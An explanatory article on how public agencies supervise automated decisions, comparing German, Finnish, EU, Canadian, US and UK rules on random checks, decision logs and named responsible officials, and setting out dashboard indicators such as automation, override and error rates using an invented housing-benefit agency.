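# Monitoring and auditing automated decisions in public administration: dashboards, sampling and the work of the AI supervisor

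## What does an AI supervisor in a public agency do?

An AI supervisor in a public agency is an official who oversees the decisions a computer system makes in the agency's name. The supervisor monitors the decisions as a whole, checks some of them afterwards, and has the system changed or stopped when it goes wrong, but does not approve each decision before it takes effect. Agencies need a supervisor once they let software decide cases that no official reads first, as benefit offices in Scotland and Finland already do.

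An *automatically processed case* is one that software decides and carries out without an official's prior approval. The software need not contain any AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) is the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions. Its briefing on human oversight, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), covers both systems that run on predefined rules and systems that use AI.

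### One application, from intake to later check

An invented agency, used here as an example, pays a monthly housing supplement to people on low incomes. Its system decides 10,000 cases a month automatically. The system mostly applies fixed rules, but it uses a learned model to find the rent in the leases that applicants upload.

A tenant fills in the web form and attaches a lease. The system opens a record in the *decision log*, which stores what it received, did and decided in each case. It then compares the tenant's declared income with the tax register and takes the rent from the lease. If the figures agree and the tenant meets the criteria, the system grants the supplement, sends a notice and starts the payments. Otherwise, it hands the case to an official, which is called a *referral*. Weeks later, an official may pull the file from the log and recheck it from the start. Officials never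 recheck most files. The AI supervisor learns about those from the log, from complaints, and by inference from the files that were rechecked.

Real processes work in much the same way. For the Scottish Child Payment, a benefit for low-income families, mygov.scot's *Automated decision making* lists four steps: the parent applies, a computer checks the award criteria, the computer makes the award if the case meets them, and a case worker takes over if it does not. For disability benefits that are moving to Scotland from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, the computer checks the personal details and award information that the department has shared, and the case goes to a case worker if there is a mismatch. Finland's benefits agency, Kela, states in every automated decision that it was automatic and explains where to get more information and how to appeal.

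Agencies differ in what they let the system do alone. Social Security Scotland automates only outcomes in the applicant's favour. Finland's land survey, Maanmittauslaitos, transfers a matter to an officer if information is missing or the decision would be negative. Kela also cancels some benefits automatically, for instance when a register shows that the recipient has died or when the recipient has not answered a request for information. These differences matter to a supervisor because they affect who will notice errors. A family that receives too much has little reason to complain, so where a system only grants, complaints will reveal few of its mistakes and later checks have to find the rest. Someone whose benefit is wrongly cancelled loses money at once and has reason to complain, but a person who missed the agency's letter may well miss the appeal deadline too.

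An automated system may fail to refer a case to an official when it should. In the EDPS's example, a welfare system should alert an official when income records conflict with what the applicant declared, or when someone's hardship is undocumented. But the EDPS warns against assuming that this will happen. A system can register high uncertainty and decide anyway if nobody built in a way to hand the case over. In Finland's employment services, written rules determine in advance which matters enter the automated process, which leave it and which are handled partly by people, according to Työmarkkinatori, the services' online job-market service. An AI supervisor still has to look for cases that such rules missed, because no official has seen them.

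### Rules, learned models and agents

The possible errors depend on the kind of system. In rule-based automation, programmers turn the law into explicit conditions, such as an income limit for each household size. The same facts always give the same result, and an official can trace how the system reached it. Kela uses only this kind of automation for its automated decisions, excluding machine learning and statistical modelling, and only for matters that it can settle by applying legislation to undisputed facts. But if a programmer misreads the statute, the system will misapply it in every case that the rule covers.

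In machine learning, developers show a program thousands of old leases with the rent marked, and the program adjusts itself until it finds the rent in new ones most of the time. Nobody wrote down the rule it follows, so its errors are harder to predict. Its performance can also get worse as leases change, which engineers call drift.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task through several steps and actions by itself. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) quotes US officials discussing systems that retrieve information, call other software tools and act on employees' behalf. At the invented agency, an agent might spot a missing page in a lease, write to the landlord, read the reply and update the file. Public bodies are at an early stage with agents. The EDPS's *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026) reports that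 the EU's institutions had more than a hundred AI systems in use or under development, with generative AI dominant. It adds that the institutions were exploring agents and would probably adopt them soon.

### Approving each decision or supervising the flow

Officials can oversee such a system in two basic ways. Under *approval before the decision*, usually called "human in the loop", an official must confirm each outcome before it takes effect. Under *supervision of the flow*, usually called "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while officials monitor it and step in when needed. The taxonomy in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop", for people who set the objectives and review aggregate performance. In a benefits office, the "on" and "over" roles can overlap, because the same supervisor may step in on an unusual case and also review the month's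 totals.

Human approval is also hard to separate from automation. In August 2026 the US government's personnel office, OPM, told agencies how to classify AI in hiring. OPM regards the AI's output as a principal basis for a decision if officials merely ratify it without independently reviewing the underlying record, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*. The EDPS similarly says that an agency should treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when officials lean heavily on its recommendations. It therefore matters whether the official examined the case, and a confirmation click does little to prove that.

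Ivanov (2023), in *Automated decision-making*, concluded that full automation suits quick, standardised and frequent decisions where a mistake does little harm, while complex decisions with serious ethical issues need a human in or on the loop. Benefit decisions fit this scheme badly because they are frequent and standardised, but a wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay its rent. One way around this is to automate only favourable decisions, as Scotland does.

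A supervisor who checks decisions afterwards and finds a fault in March can compensate the people it affected in February but cannot undo what it did to them. The EDPS considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because an official can still intervene before the output takes effect. But *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that the EDPS quotes at length, argues that no human can check in real time that a computer is following its rules correctly. At most, a person can judge at some "meta level" whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge was criticising the job, which the paper calls impossible, but this is also a fair description of supervising a flow of benefits decisions. The difference is that a benefits supervisor has days or weeks instead of seconds and can reopen any file.

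### Who does what

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, an agency cannot show that its oversight works by counting the files it has checked.

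They then separate at least three layers:

- **Real-time oversight** deals with single outputs. Someone halts, changes or overrides an output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient.
- **Systemic oversight** deals with patterns, often over days or weeks. The remedy is to recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system, or to change the work around it.
- **Compliance oversight** enforces legal and contractual duties. In their hospital example, a compliance officer uses patient reports to order that developers retrain a model.

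An AI supervisor works mainly in the systemic layer. When an agency stops requiring approval before each decision, the real-time layer covers only referred cases and any automatic stops in the system, so the people who look at patterns have to do more of the oversight. At the invented agency, the work divides as follows.

| Role | Looks at | Can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of single cases | One file at a time, after a referral or for a later check | Decide the case or correct the outcome |
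| AI supervisor | All automatic decisions together, plus some single files | Have the system changed or stopped |
| Process owner | The benefit as a whole: results, cost, legality | Order and fund changes, accept the remaining risk |
| Internal audit | Whether the other three do their work | Report to the head of the agency |
| Outside auditor | The agency's controls and results | Report to parliament or the public |

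Suppose a large landlord introduces a new lease that states the rent with heating included. The supplement covers rent without heating, but the model uses the larger sum, so the landlord's tenants start to receive too much. None of them complains. A reviewer who checks one of these files replaces the system's outcome with the right one (an *override*) and may assume the mistake is a one-off. The supervisor is better placed to see that rents at this landlord all jumped in the same month, which points to a *systematic error*, a single fault that makes many similar cases wrong. The supervisor temporarily has the system refer all of this landlord's leases to officials. The process owner decides how to repair the model and who pays. A year later, internal audit examines why the agency took six weeks to notice the error.

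Governments have begun to set out parts of this division of work in policy. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) requires each US federal agency to have a chief AI officer, and the larger agencies to have a governance board chaired by a deputy secretary or equivalent official. Trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" identify and accept the risks of each use. OMB encourages agencies to choose people who are already accountable for the program's results, whom the table calls process owners. Outside auditors can also review the guidance itself. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found OMB's guidance unclear on how agencies should evaluate and audit AI systems that process sensitive information.

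One person can hold several of these roles, as Gaube and colleagues point out. In a small agency the supervisor will probably also review single cases, which keeps the supervisor close to the files. But having supervisors audit their own checks defeats the purpose of the audit. Adding people can also weaken oversight. When Gaube and colleagues applied their scheme to a hiring process with two designated overseers, they saw a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other. They also tried the scheme on air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The scheme, which grew out of expert discussions, helps an agency see which roles it has not filled, but nobody has yet shown that a benefits office organised this way makes fewer mistakes.

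"AI supervisor" is not a settled job title. LOTI, London's office for local-government technology, reports in *Humans in the Loop* that the city's councils increasingly designate an officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for a system. The Library of Congress has a role called "AI ops" for the operational work behind staff projects. Singapore firms have "AI agent managers", who direct AI agents and review what they produce. A recruiter quoted in CNA's *More Singapore workers managing bots as firms ramp up AI use* said AI is changing the content of jobs much faster than their titles.

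In Europe, "AI supervisor" can also mean a regulator. In *Safe and Ethical AI*, a post for Europe Day 2026, Cervera Navas describes the EDPS as "the AI Supervisor" for the EU's institutions, agencies and bodies. The EDPS supervises the AI systems of about 80 bodies from outside, under product-safety rules. That is a very different job from that of an official inside an agency who checks housing files to see whether the system got the rent right.

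### Why agencies are giving up approval of every case

The plainest reason is the time it would take. If an official at the invented agency needed ten minutes to read each case and confirm the outcome, checking a month's 10,000 cases would take almost 1,700 hours, or about twelve people working full time. A file with a lease and an income history could take longer than ten minutes.

The US Department of Transportation unit that regulates trucking and bus companies handles about 500,000 inspections a year and suspects that it misses many fraudulent carriers. In May 2026 Ankur Saini, chief product and technology officer for several of the department's units, including this one, argued that at that volume he saw no option for such uses but to take the human out of the loop: "Otherwise your human will always be your limiting factor." But according to FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out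 of the AI loop*, AI agents would begin with low-risk tasks such as requesting documents from a carrier, and Saini acknowledged that government must be able to explain and justify its decisions.

At a conference in Washington in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called a human in the loop "untenable" because, after cutbacks, "we just don't have the resources anymore". *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) also lists his conditions for letting agents run without a person: minimal privileges, a sound risk management framework, an analysis of the networks, and a buffer zone between the agency's network and the outside. Tools would do the work and report back, under continuous monitoring.

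The argument from money proves less than the argument from volume. An agency that is short of staff cannot approve every case, but the cases it doesn't approve may still be decided wrongly. The safeguards Rojas listed come from computer security and limit what an agent can reach and damage. Even an agent with minimal privileges can still reject an eligible applicant. To catch such errors, an agency needs people to check decisions. This also costs money, though it would take far fewer people than approving every case.

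Other officials objected to the whole direction. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said in May that her office would never take the human being "out of the equation", and Tiffany Swygert, of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, said that its work is too complex for AI to replace people. Supervision of the flow, which keeps people in charge without having them sign off on every case, is compatible with both statements but not with the position of Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection. Speaking at the same event as Rojas, Phogat said that a human has "always to be in the loop". He compared AI to a gun in the hands of a child, where whoever handed over the gun remains responsible for the consequences.

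Phogat is right that an agency answers for a decision whether or not an official read it first. But whether an official must read each one depends on how much good the reading does, and people who confirm a machine's output all day tend to accept it without checking enough (*automation bias*). Much of the disagreement between Phogat and Saini may also come from the cases they have in mind. Saini spoke of offloading "benign" decisions. An agency can withdraw a mistaken request for a trucking company's papers the next day, but few mistakes at a border are as easy to reverse.

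## What does the law require agencies to check?

Most laws on automated decisions regulate what an agency does before it switches a system on, or what people can demand once they have received a decision. Few require the agency to check its past decisions for mistakes. Of the laws compared here, only the German tax code requires officials to check randomly selected cases. Finland requires agencies to monitor whether their automatic decisions are correct and to deal with errors, but lets them choose the method. Canada relies mainly on advance assessment and publication. In the EU, data protection law gives people rights against purely automatic decisions, while the AI Act's duties on human oversight will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

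The laws also differ in scope, with some applying only to systems that use fixed rules and others only to AI. The hypothetical housing agency uses both, so a law may cover one part of its process but not the other.

### Germany: a full check of cases picked by lot

Since 2017 German tax offices have been able to issue tax assessments that no official has seen. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code allows this unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can give such a reason in a field that the return must contain, and an entry there takes the return out of the fully automatic process.

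For the remaining returns, tax offices may use a risk management system, software that sorts returns by whether they need further investigation. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a book chapter on the reform, the system is meant to detect risky cases and so prevent tax evasion, and officials must check the cases it flags. But if the software misses a type of error altogether, officials will never see the returns that contain it, and the lack of corrections will look like proof that the software works.

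Section 88(5) guards against this. Officials must review the cases that the system sorts out, and they must be able to select other cases themselves. The system must also pick a "sufficient number" of cases at random for officials to review comprehensively. The authorities must regularly examine whether the system is meeting its objectives.

The word "comprehensive" matters because officials handling an ordinary flagged case usually check only the prompts the system issues, for instance about a figure that differs sharply from last year's. The audit court of Rhineland-Palatinate, which has examined how tax offices apply the rule, points out in *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) that reviewers of a randomly chosen case must look beyond the prompts. Suppose 200 of the housing agency's 10,000 cases this month involve the landlord whose leases state the rent with heating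 included. The system issues no prompt because the amounts look plausible. A random sample of 100 files would contain two of these cases on average, but only a reviewer who reads the lease itself would find the error.

The Code sets no figure for "sufficient", and the same subsection requires authorities to take cost-effectiveness into account. It also forbids publishing details of the risk system if this could jeopardise consistent and lawful taxation. Secrecy makes sense for the thresholds, since a taxpayer who knew them could declare an amount just below. There is less reason to keep the size of the random sample secret, because knowing it would not help anyone avoid selection, and outsiders need it to judge whether the check is of much use.

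The Code also does not specify when the random check must take place. A system that sorts incoming returns can send the selected ones to an official before it has issued anything, so the official's assessment replaces the automatic one. The tax office then learns about the system's error rate only if it keeps the result the system would have issued and compares the two. The Code does not expressly require this comparison, though it is hard to see how an office could properly review the system without it.

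Two other provisions make the random check more important. The office may also correct, amend or withdraw assessments automatically, so it can change a decision without involving an official. And under the Code, data that third parties such as employers must report count as the taxpayer's own statement, unless the taxpayer says otherwise in the return. If an employer reports the wrong wage and the taxpayer does not notice, there may be no conflict for the software to detect.

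The German rule applies regardless of the technology used. The University of Antwerp's *State of use of AI tax systems* lists risk scoring and automated verification of returns among the uses of machine learning in German taxation. In North Rhine-Westphalia, four pilot tax offices were to start using an AI module alongside the established risk system in May 2025, according to PwC Deutschland's *Nordrhein-Westfalen setzt als erstes Bundesland auf Künstliche Intelligenz in der Steuerveranlagung* (2025). The random check matters more with a learned model because its errors are harder to predict.

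### Finland: named people, written rules and a duty to act on errors

Finnish agencies began automating decisions before Parliament legislated for it. According to a committee report from the Eduskunta, Finland's parliament, the deputy parliamentary ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice had found no sufficient legal basis for the automatic procedures of the tax administration and Kela. Parliament then passed two acts, which took effect on 1 May 2023. *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023) added chapter 8b to the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out when an authority may make decisions automatically. *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023) added chapter 6a to the Information Management Act, which sets out how the authority must run the system. Agencies had 18 months to bring existing systems into compliance.

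Under chapter 8b, an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it needs case-by-case judgment, or if an official has already made that judgment. The decision must follow processing rules that a person wrote in advance. Hirvonen (2023) noted while the bill was before parliament that its scope is limited to rule-based and fully automated decisions. The housing agency therefore probably could not use its learned model to set the rent. An official would have to confirm the figure before the agency could complete the case automatically using the fixed rules.

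Chapter 6a contains the duties that matter most to an AI supervisor:

- **Records.** For at least five years after each decision, the authority must be able to show which processing rules decided the case and at which stages a person took part. This makes a usable decision log a legal necessity.
- **Testing.** Before launch, and again whenever it changes the procedure, the authority must verify that the system does what the approved documentation describes. It must name a person responsible for this.
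- **Monitoring.** After launch it must monitor the quality of the decisions and whether their content is correct. Watching for crashes and delays is not enough.
- **Errors.** If it finds an error that could affect the content of a decision, it must take corrective measures without delay and document the error, its effects and the measures. It must name a person responsible for monitoring and for handling errors.

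Another section extends the criminal liability of civil servants to other public employees who carry out these duties, except for the penalty of removal from office. Under the act, the people who write, test and monitor the rules are responsible, because no official makes the individual decision any more.

If a badly written rule had let the landlord's leases into a Finnish system, the agency would have to document the effects as well as repair the rule. That would mean finding out at least roughly which tenants it had overpaid. Other legislation governs how individual decisions are corrected. Chapter 6a contains no instructions on how to look for errors, so an agency could claim to be monitoring quality whether it rechecked 500 files a month or five.

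Finnish Customs is a high-volume example of the law in practice. In 2022 it issued around 3.76 million decisions, 96% of them automatically, without using AI that learns. It normally automates only decisions that grant what the customer asked for. The exceptions are some requests to invalidate a declaration, which the system can also reject, and declarations that lapse because the customer did nothing before a deadline. From time to time, Customs gives officials cases that the system could have decided, selecting them partly by risk criteria and partly at random. This is close to the German check, although no statute prescribes it. Customs' public description of the process does not include how many cases it selects or what officials find in them.

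The KEHA Centre, an administrative body for Finland's employment services, applies the same law to statements on jobseekers' entitlement to unemployment benefit. The law requires the authority to publish a *deployment decision* explaining why it may automate a procedure. KEHA's decision, dated 14 October 2024 and available on Työmarkkinatori, goes through both acts section by section and names the head of unit who presented it and the director who approved it. KEHA reports that it has drawn up plans for testing and quality control, appointed the responsible people, and set selection criteria based on continuous risk analysis. For example, a case goes to an official if the jobseeker volunteers a statement during a hearing.

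This document explains why KEHA considers the automation lawful, but not how often it is wrong. The quality control plans appear only in a list of supporting documents. No one can appeal the deployment decision itself.

Finnish law separately gives individuals a way to get a human check. An automated decision must state that it was automatic, as Kela's decisions do, and say where to find the deployment decision. Unless the system granted what the person asked for, the person must be able to request a free review, and under the general rule an official has to decide that request. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, follows this rule. Parliament has since loosened it elsewhere. *Laki verotusmenettelystä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023) lets the tax administration grant some review requests automatically, for instance when the taxpayer submits new evidence and gets what they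 asked for. Customs has had a similar power since January 2024. At both agencies, a successful request no longer proves that an official looked at the case. A supervisor who counts reversals to find faults in the system has to include the automatic ones.

Chapter 6a also does not apply when an official approves each decision. At the patent and registration office, PRH, the system drafts some decisions that an officer then verifies and finalises, and these are not automated decisions under the law. This exemption is reasonable only if the officer really examines the drafts.

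### The European Union: one duty in force, others postponed

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. National law may authorise such decisions if it also provides suitable safeguards, and the two Finnish acts serve that purpose. In a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the body that receives it relies on it heavily. Article 22 may therefore still apply when an official makes the final decision.

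But Article 22 relies on individuals who suspect an error to ask for a person to review their case, and the agency then checks only that file. The overpaid tenants would never ask. The GDPR also requires, as a general principle, that personal data be accurate, but it does not require agencies to sample past decisions or measure how many were wrong.

The AI Act comes closer to what a supervisor does. Its high-risk category includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, so a benefits office would have to assign oversight to people with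 the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, compared with Finland's five years.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, including those used for benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 22 of the GDPR and the AI Act's bans on certain practices, such as some forms of social scoring, already apply to public agencies. A benefits office in the EU that appoints a trained overseer with the power to stop the system is doing more than the Act currently requires.

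The Act will still leave gaps in 2028. It does not cover software that only executes rules written by people, so Kela's present automation would fall outside it. The housing agency's lease reader is a harder case. The Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk, and its preamble gives the example of converting unstructured data into structured data, which is what the lease reader does when it extracts a rent figure. A developer could therefore argue for the exemption, but an agency would be unwise to rely on it, because the figure goes straight into the payment with nobody checking it first, so a misreading becomes a wrong decision.

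Article 14 covers what overseers must be able to do, and Article 26 covers who they are and what they monitor. Neither requires anyone to reopen a random sample of finished cases.

### Canada: assess first, publish, then monitor

Canada's federal rules are set by administrative instruction, not statute. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes a senior official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for completing an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes live, publishing the results, and updating the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Departments must also monitor outcomes on a schedule. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, a June 2025 amendment strengthened testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior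 officials.

The assessment is a scored questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels, which determine the safeguards required. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. A department that wants to avoid having a person approve each case therefore has an incentive to score low. Peer review by experts is meant to give some protection against wishful answers. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* argues that completing and publishing a review gives departments confidence in their systems and makes them more transparent.

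*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined how this worked for a system that sorts temporary visa applications from abroad by complexity. The system uses a learned decision tree whose branching conditions people can read. It automatically finds some applicants eligible but cannot refuse anyone. An officer still screens every applicant for admissibility, makes the final decision, and may reconsider eligibility if something in the file casts doubt on it. Officers don't see the sorting rules or the system's analysis, so that neither can sway them.

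The immigration department's assessment put the system at level 2, "moderate". According to Das and colleagues, that level requires peer review, quarterly reviews, basic bias testing, a way for people to override the system and a way for applicants to seek redress. The department reported that it kept audit trails and logged overrides. But many of the documents are not public, so outsiders cannot see how often officers overturned a finding of eligibility. That figure would have been one of the few public signs of how the system performs on real cases, though an imperfect one, because officers reopen eligibility only when they notice something that concerns them.

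The National Research Council's peer review concentrated on the model. The reviewers praised the documentation, endorsed retraining every three months and recommended monitoring the retraining. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept decision trees because it could explain them. The review was useful before launch, but it could not establish whether the following year's decisions were right. The reviewers also did not evaluate how officers handled their part.

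The researchers then compared the official documents with what applicants wrote. They collected 3,227 Reddit posts on Canadian immigration and grouped them by topic. About 5% fell into three groups specific to temporary visas. In these posts, applicants tried to work out why officers had refused them, compared waiting times and discussed when to apply. One poster reported that the processing time had risen from around 210 days to more than 390. Others described a job offer that would not be held open, or parents who might miss a birth. The department had rated the system's effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the system automated only favourable findings.

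Reddit users are not a representative sample of visa applicants, and their posts do not link any particular delay or refusal to the sorting system. But the study exposes a weakness in the argument for automating only favourable decisions. A system that never refuses anyone can still determine who waits, and checking whether each finding of eligibility was correct would not reveal this. Only nine of the 65 risk questions in the assessment call for a long written answer, so a department has little room to describe such effects even if it has thought of them.

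### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US rules are closer to Canada's than to Germany's. OMB's memorandum of April 2025 defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices for such uses or stop them. These practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, training for operators and a way for people to appeal. Agencies must also monitor the AI after launch, with periodic human review "where feasible". This is the closest the memorandum comes to requiring checks of issued decisions, but it does not mention random selection, and an overstretched agency could easily say that review is not feasible. Chief AI officers can also waive individual practices. As in the EU, the definition of AI excludes software that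 only follows human-written rules.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that allow automation more freely. They took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement was meaningful, an agency must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. The new rules generally permit significant automated decisions, which the old law allowed only in a few situations, as long as the agency tells people about the decision and lets them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits apply where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records.

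The British test is whether officials are meaningfully involved in a decision, which is the right question to ask about an official who merely confirms outcomes. An agency could answer it with evidence such as how long officials spend on a case and how often they disagree with the system. If the agency concludes that their involvement is not meaningful, the individual gains a set of rights, much as under the GDPR, but this does not oblige the agency to search its past decisions for errors.

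The table compares the laws on three points. "Result" means what a check of real decisions found, as distinct from documents about the system.

| Law | Is a random check compulsory? | Is a responsible official named? | Is a result published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Fiscal Code | Yes, but with no set number | No | No; details of the risk system may be secret |
| Finland, 2023 acts | No; monitoring is compulsory, the method is open | Yes, for testing and for monitoring and errors | No; only the deployment decision |
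| EU, GDPR Article 22 | No | No | No |
| EU, AI Act (from December 2027 for benefits) | No | Yes, the agency must assign overseers | No |
| Canada, federal directive | No; scheduled monitoring is compulsory | Yes, normally an assistant deputy minister | Partly; mainly the assessment and peer review |
| US, OMB memorandum | No; periodic human review "where feasible" | Yes, officials who accept the risk | No; agencies publish a list of AI uses |
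| UK, 2025 act | No | No | No |

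## What should a dashboard of automatically processed cases show?

A dashboard of automatically processed cases should show how many cases the system decided alone and how many it handed to officials. It should also show how often someone later changed the outcome, how long people waited, and what share of the checked decisions was wrong. Most of these figures need a breakdown by type of case, because an average over 10,000 decisions can hide a fault that affects 200 of them. All of the figures come from the decision log, so they leave out events the system never recorded and errors nobody has found.

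### What the decision log has to contain

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* asks for decision logs and audit trails, a record of every override, and a display of confidence scores with the system's outputs. It does not prescribe the individual fields. At the housing agency, a usable log would contain at least these:

| Field | Example | What the supervisor needs it for |
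|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their source | Income of €1,450 from the web form and from the tax register; rent of €780 from page 2 of the lease | Rechecking the case; tracing wrong data to where it came from |
| System version | Rule set 14.2, lease reader 3.1 | Seeing whether an error began with an update |
| Rule or score applied | Income limit for a household of two | Finding every other case that the same rule decided |
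| Confidence | 0.97 for the rent | Checking whether the model is right when it is confident |
| Route | Automatic, or referred because the two incomes differ | Automation and referral rates |
| Outcome | Proposed: €210 a month. Issued: €210 a month | Override rate |
| Times | Application, decision, first action by an official | Waiting times |
| Later events | Complaint, appeal, check or changed amount, with date and reason | Reversal and error rates |

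Confidence is a learned model's numerical estimate of how likely its output is to be right. Fixed rules produce no such estimate. The supervisor should check whether the confidence is reliable, since a model can report high confidence in a wrong output. When officials check the rent in leases with a confidence of about 0.97, they should find it correct about 97 times in 100. If they find it correct only 85 times, the model's confidence is a poor basis for deciding which leases to refer.

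The log has to keep the values themselves, not just a link to the tax register. The register may show a different income next year, and a reviewer could not then tell whether the system had misread the figure or the figure had changed. The log must also record both the proposed and the issued outcome. If an official's correction overwrites the system's proposal, the agency loses its evidence that the official and the system disagreed.

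Later events, such as complaints and appeals, cause the most trouble in practice because they are usually stored in a different computer system. The agency needs to use the same case number in every system. It should also open the record when the application arrives rather than when the system decides, so that people who give up while waiting are recorded too. For an AI agent, the log would have to cover every step as well as the result.

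### From the log to the indicators

Suppose the housing agency receives 12,500 applications in March. The system decides 10,000 of them and refers 2,500 to officials. In 2,000 of the referred cases it proposes an outcome, and officials replace 300 of these proposals. Officials recheck a random sample of 400 automatic decisions and find 8 wrong. Within six months, complaints and appeals lead the agency to change 60 of the 10,000 automatic decisions.

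| Indicator | Calculation | March |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | Cases decided without an official ÷ all applications | 10,000 ÷ 12,500 = 80% |
| Referral rate | Cases handed to an official ÷ all applications | 2,500 ÷ 12,500 = 20% |
| Override rate, referred cases | Proposals replaced ÷ proposals that an official examined | 300 ÷ 2,000 = 15% |
| Reversal rate after complaints and appeals | Automatic decisions changed within six months ÷ automatic decisions issued in March | 60 ÷ 10,000 = 0.6% |
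| Error rate in checked cases | Decisions found wrong ÷ decisions checked | 8 ÷ 400 = 2% |

Most mistakes with these indicators come from dividing by the wrong number. If the agency divided the 8 errors by all 10,000 decisions, it would report an error rate of 0.08%, which is misleadingly low because officials left 9,600 cases unread. The override rate in referred cases also does not measure the error rate of the whole system. The system refers cases that are difficult for it to decide, so officials should be expected to disagree with it more often in those cases.

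A dashboard should count each reversal in the month the agency issued the original decision. Appeals can take months, so the latest decisions always seem the best. To compare months fairly, the dashboard should allow the same amount of time for reversals after each month's decisions. It should show changes that follow the agency's own checks on a separate line, because otherwise the reversal rate will rise whenever officials check more cases, and the agency will look worse for being careful.

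The last two rows of the table are more useful together. An error rate of 2% among randomly picked cases suggests about 200 wrong decisions in March. Complaints and appeals corrected 60, so an agency that counted only reversals would have missed most of its errors.

The dashboard should show more than the average processing time. If officials closed ten referred cases after 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 30 and 74 days, the median is 5.5 days, but the 90th percentile, the time within which nine out of ten people had an answer, is 30 days, and one person waited 74. The supervisor should calculate these figures for referred cases alone. When the system decides 80% of applications within minutes and refers the rest, the 90th percentile for all applications is only the median wait for referred cases, so it doesn't show the very long waits.

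Times for closed cases also leave out everyone who is still waiting. The US Department of Veterans Affairs has dealt with this in its weekly figures on disability claims, which people decide with the help of software. VBA's *The Monday Morning Workload Report* (2021), a guide from the department's Veterans Benefits Administration, defines an average time for completed claims, an average age for pending claims, and a count of claims pending for more than 125 days. An agency needs both averages because the average for completed claims rises when staff finally close their oldest cases and stays low if they leave those cases open.

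A single start-to-finish time may also hide where the delay occurs. In *Faster Decisions, Stronger Outcomes*, a statement to Congress for the organisation Veterans of Foreign Wars, Gallucci (2026) asked VA to assess each stage of a claim separately. The recent bottlenecks were almost entirely in gathering evidence and arranging medical examinations, while the steps that VA controlled directly took days or ran automatically. At the housing agency, the same breakdown would show whether a case is waiting for an official or for a missing page of the lease.

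Breakdowns by case type show where errors are concentrated, just as timing each stage shows where delays occur. If heating adds €90 to each of the 200 rents at the landlord with the new leases, the average rent rises by €90 at that landlord but by only €1.80 across all 10,000 cases, which nobody would notice. The supervisor cannot know in advance which breakdown will reveal the next fault, but system version, data source, municipality, household type and large landlords are sensible places to start. Breakdowns by language or disability can show whether the system treats some groups worse, though the agency needs a lawful basis for holding such data.

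### What a change in an indicator can mean

A rising automation rate can mean that applicants have started to fill in the form properly, that the agency has lowered the confidence the system needs before it decides alone, or that a safeguard has failed. Suppose the connection to the tax register breaks, and the system treats a missing income as "no mismatch found". It stops referring cases for conflicting incomes, so more cases go through automatically and waiting times fall. The figures on the dashboard would improve even though the system had stopped checking incomes.

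For the same reason, agencies learn little about quality by comparing their automation rates. In Catalonia, the city of Girona uses AI to sort residents' general requests and assign them to the right office. AOC's *Girona uses artificial intelligence to automatically classify generic instances* reports that the system handles 86% of them automatically. Another council with a rate of 80% may have more difficult documents, or may require higher confidence before processing a document automatically.

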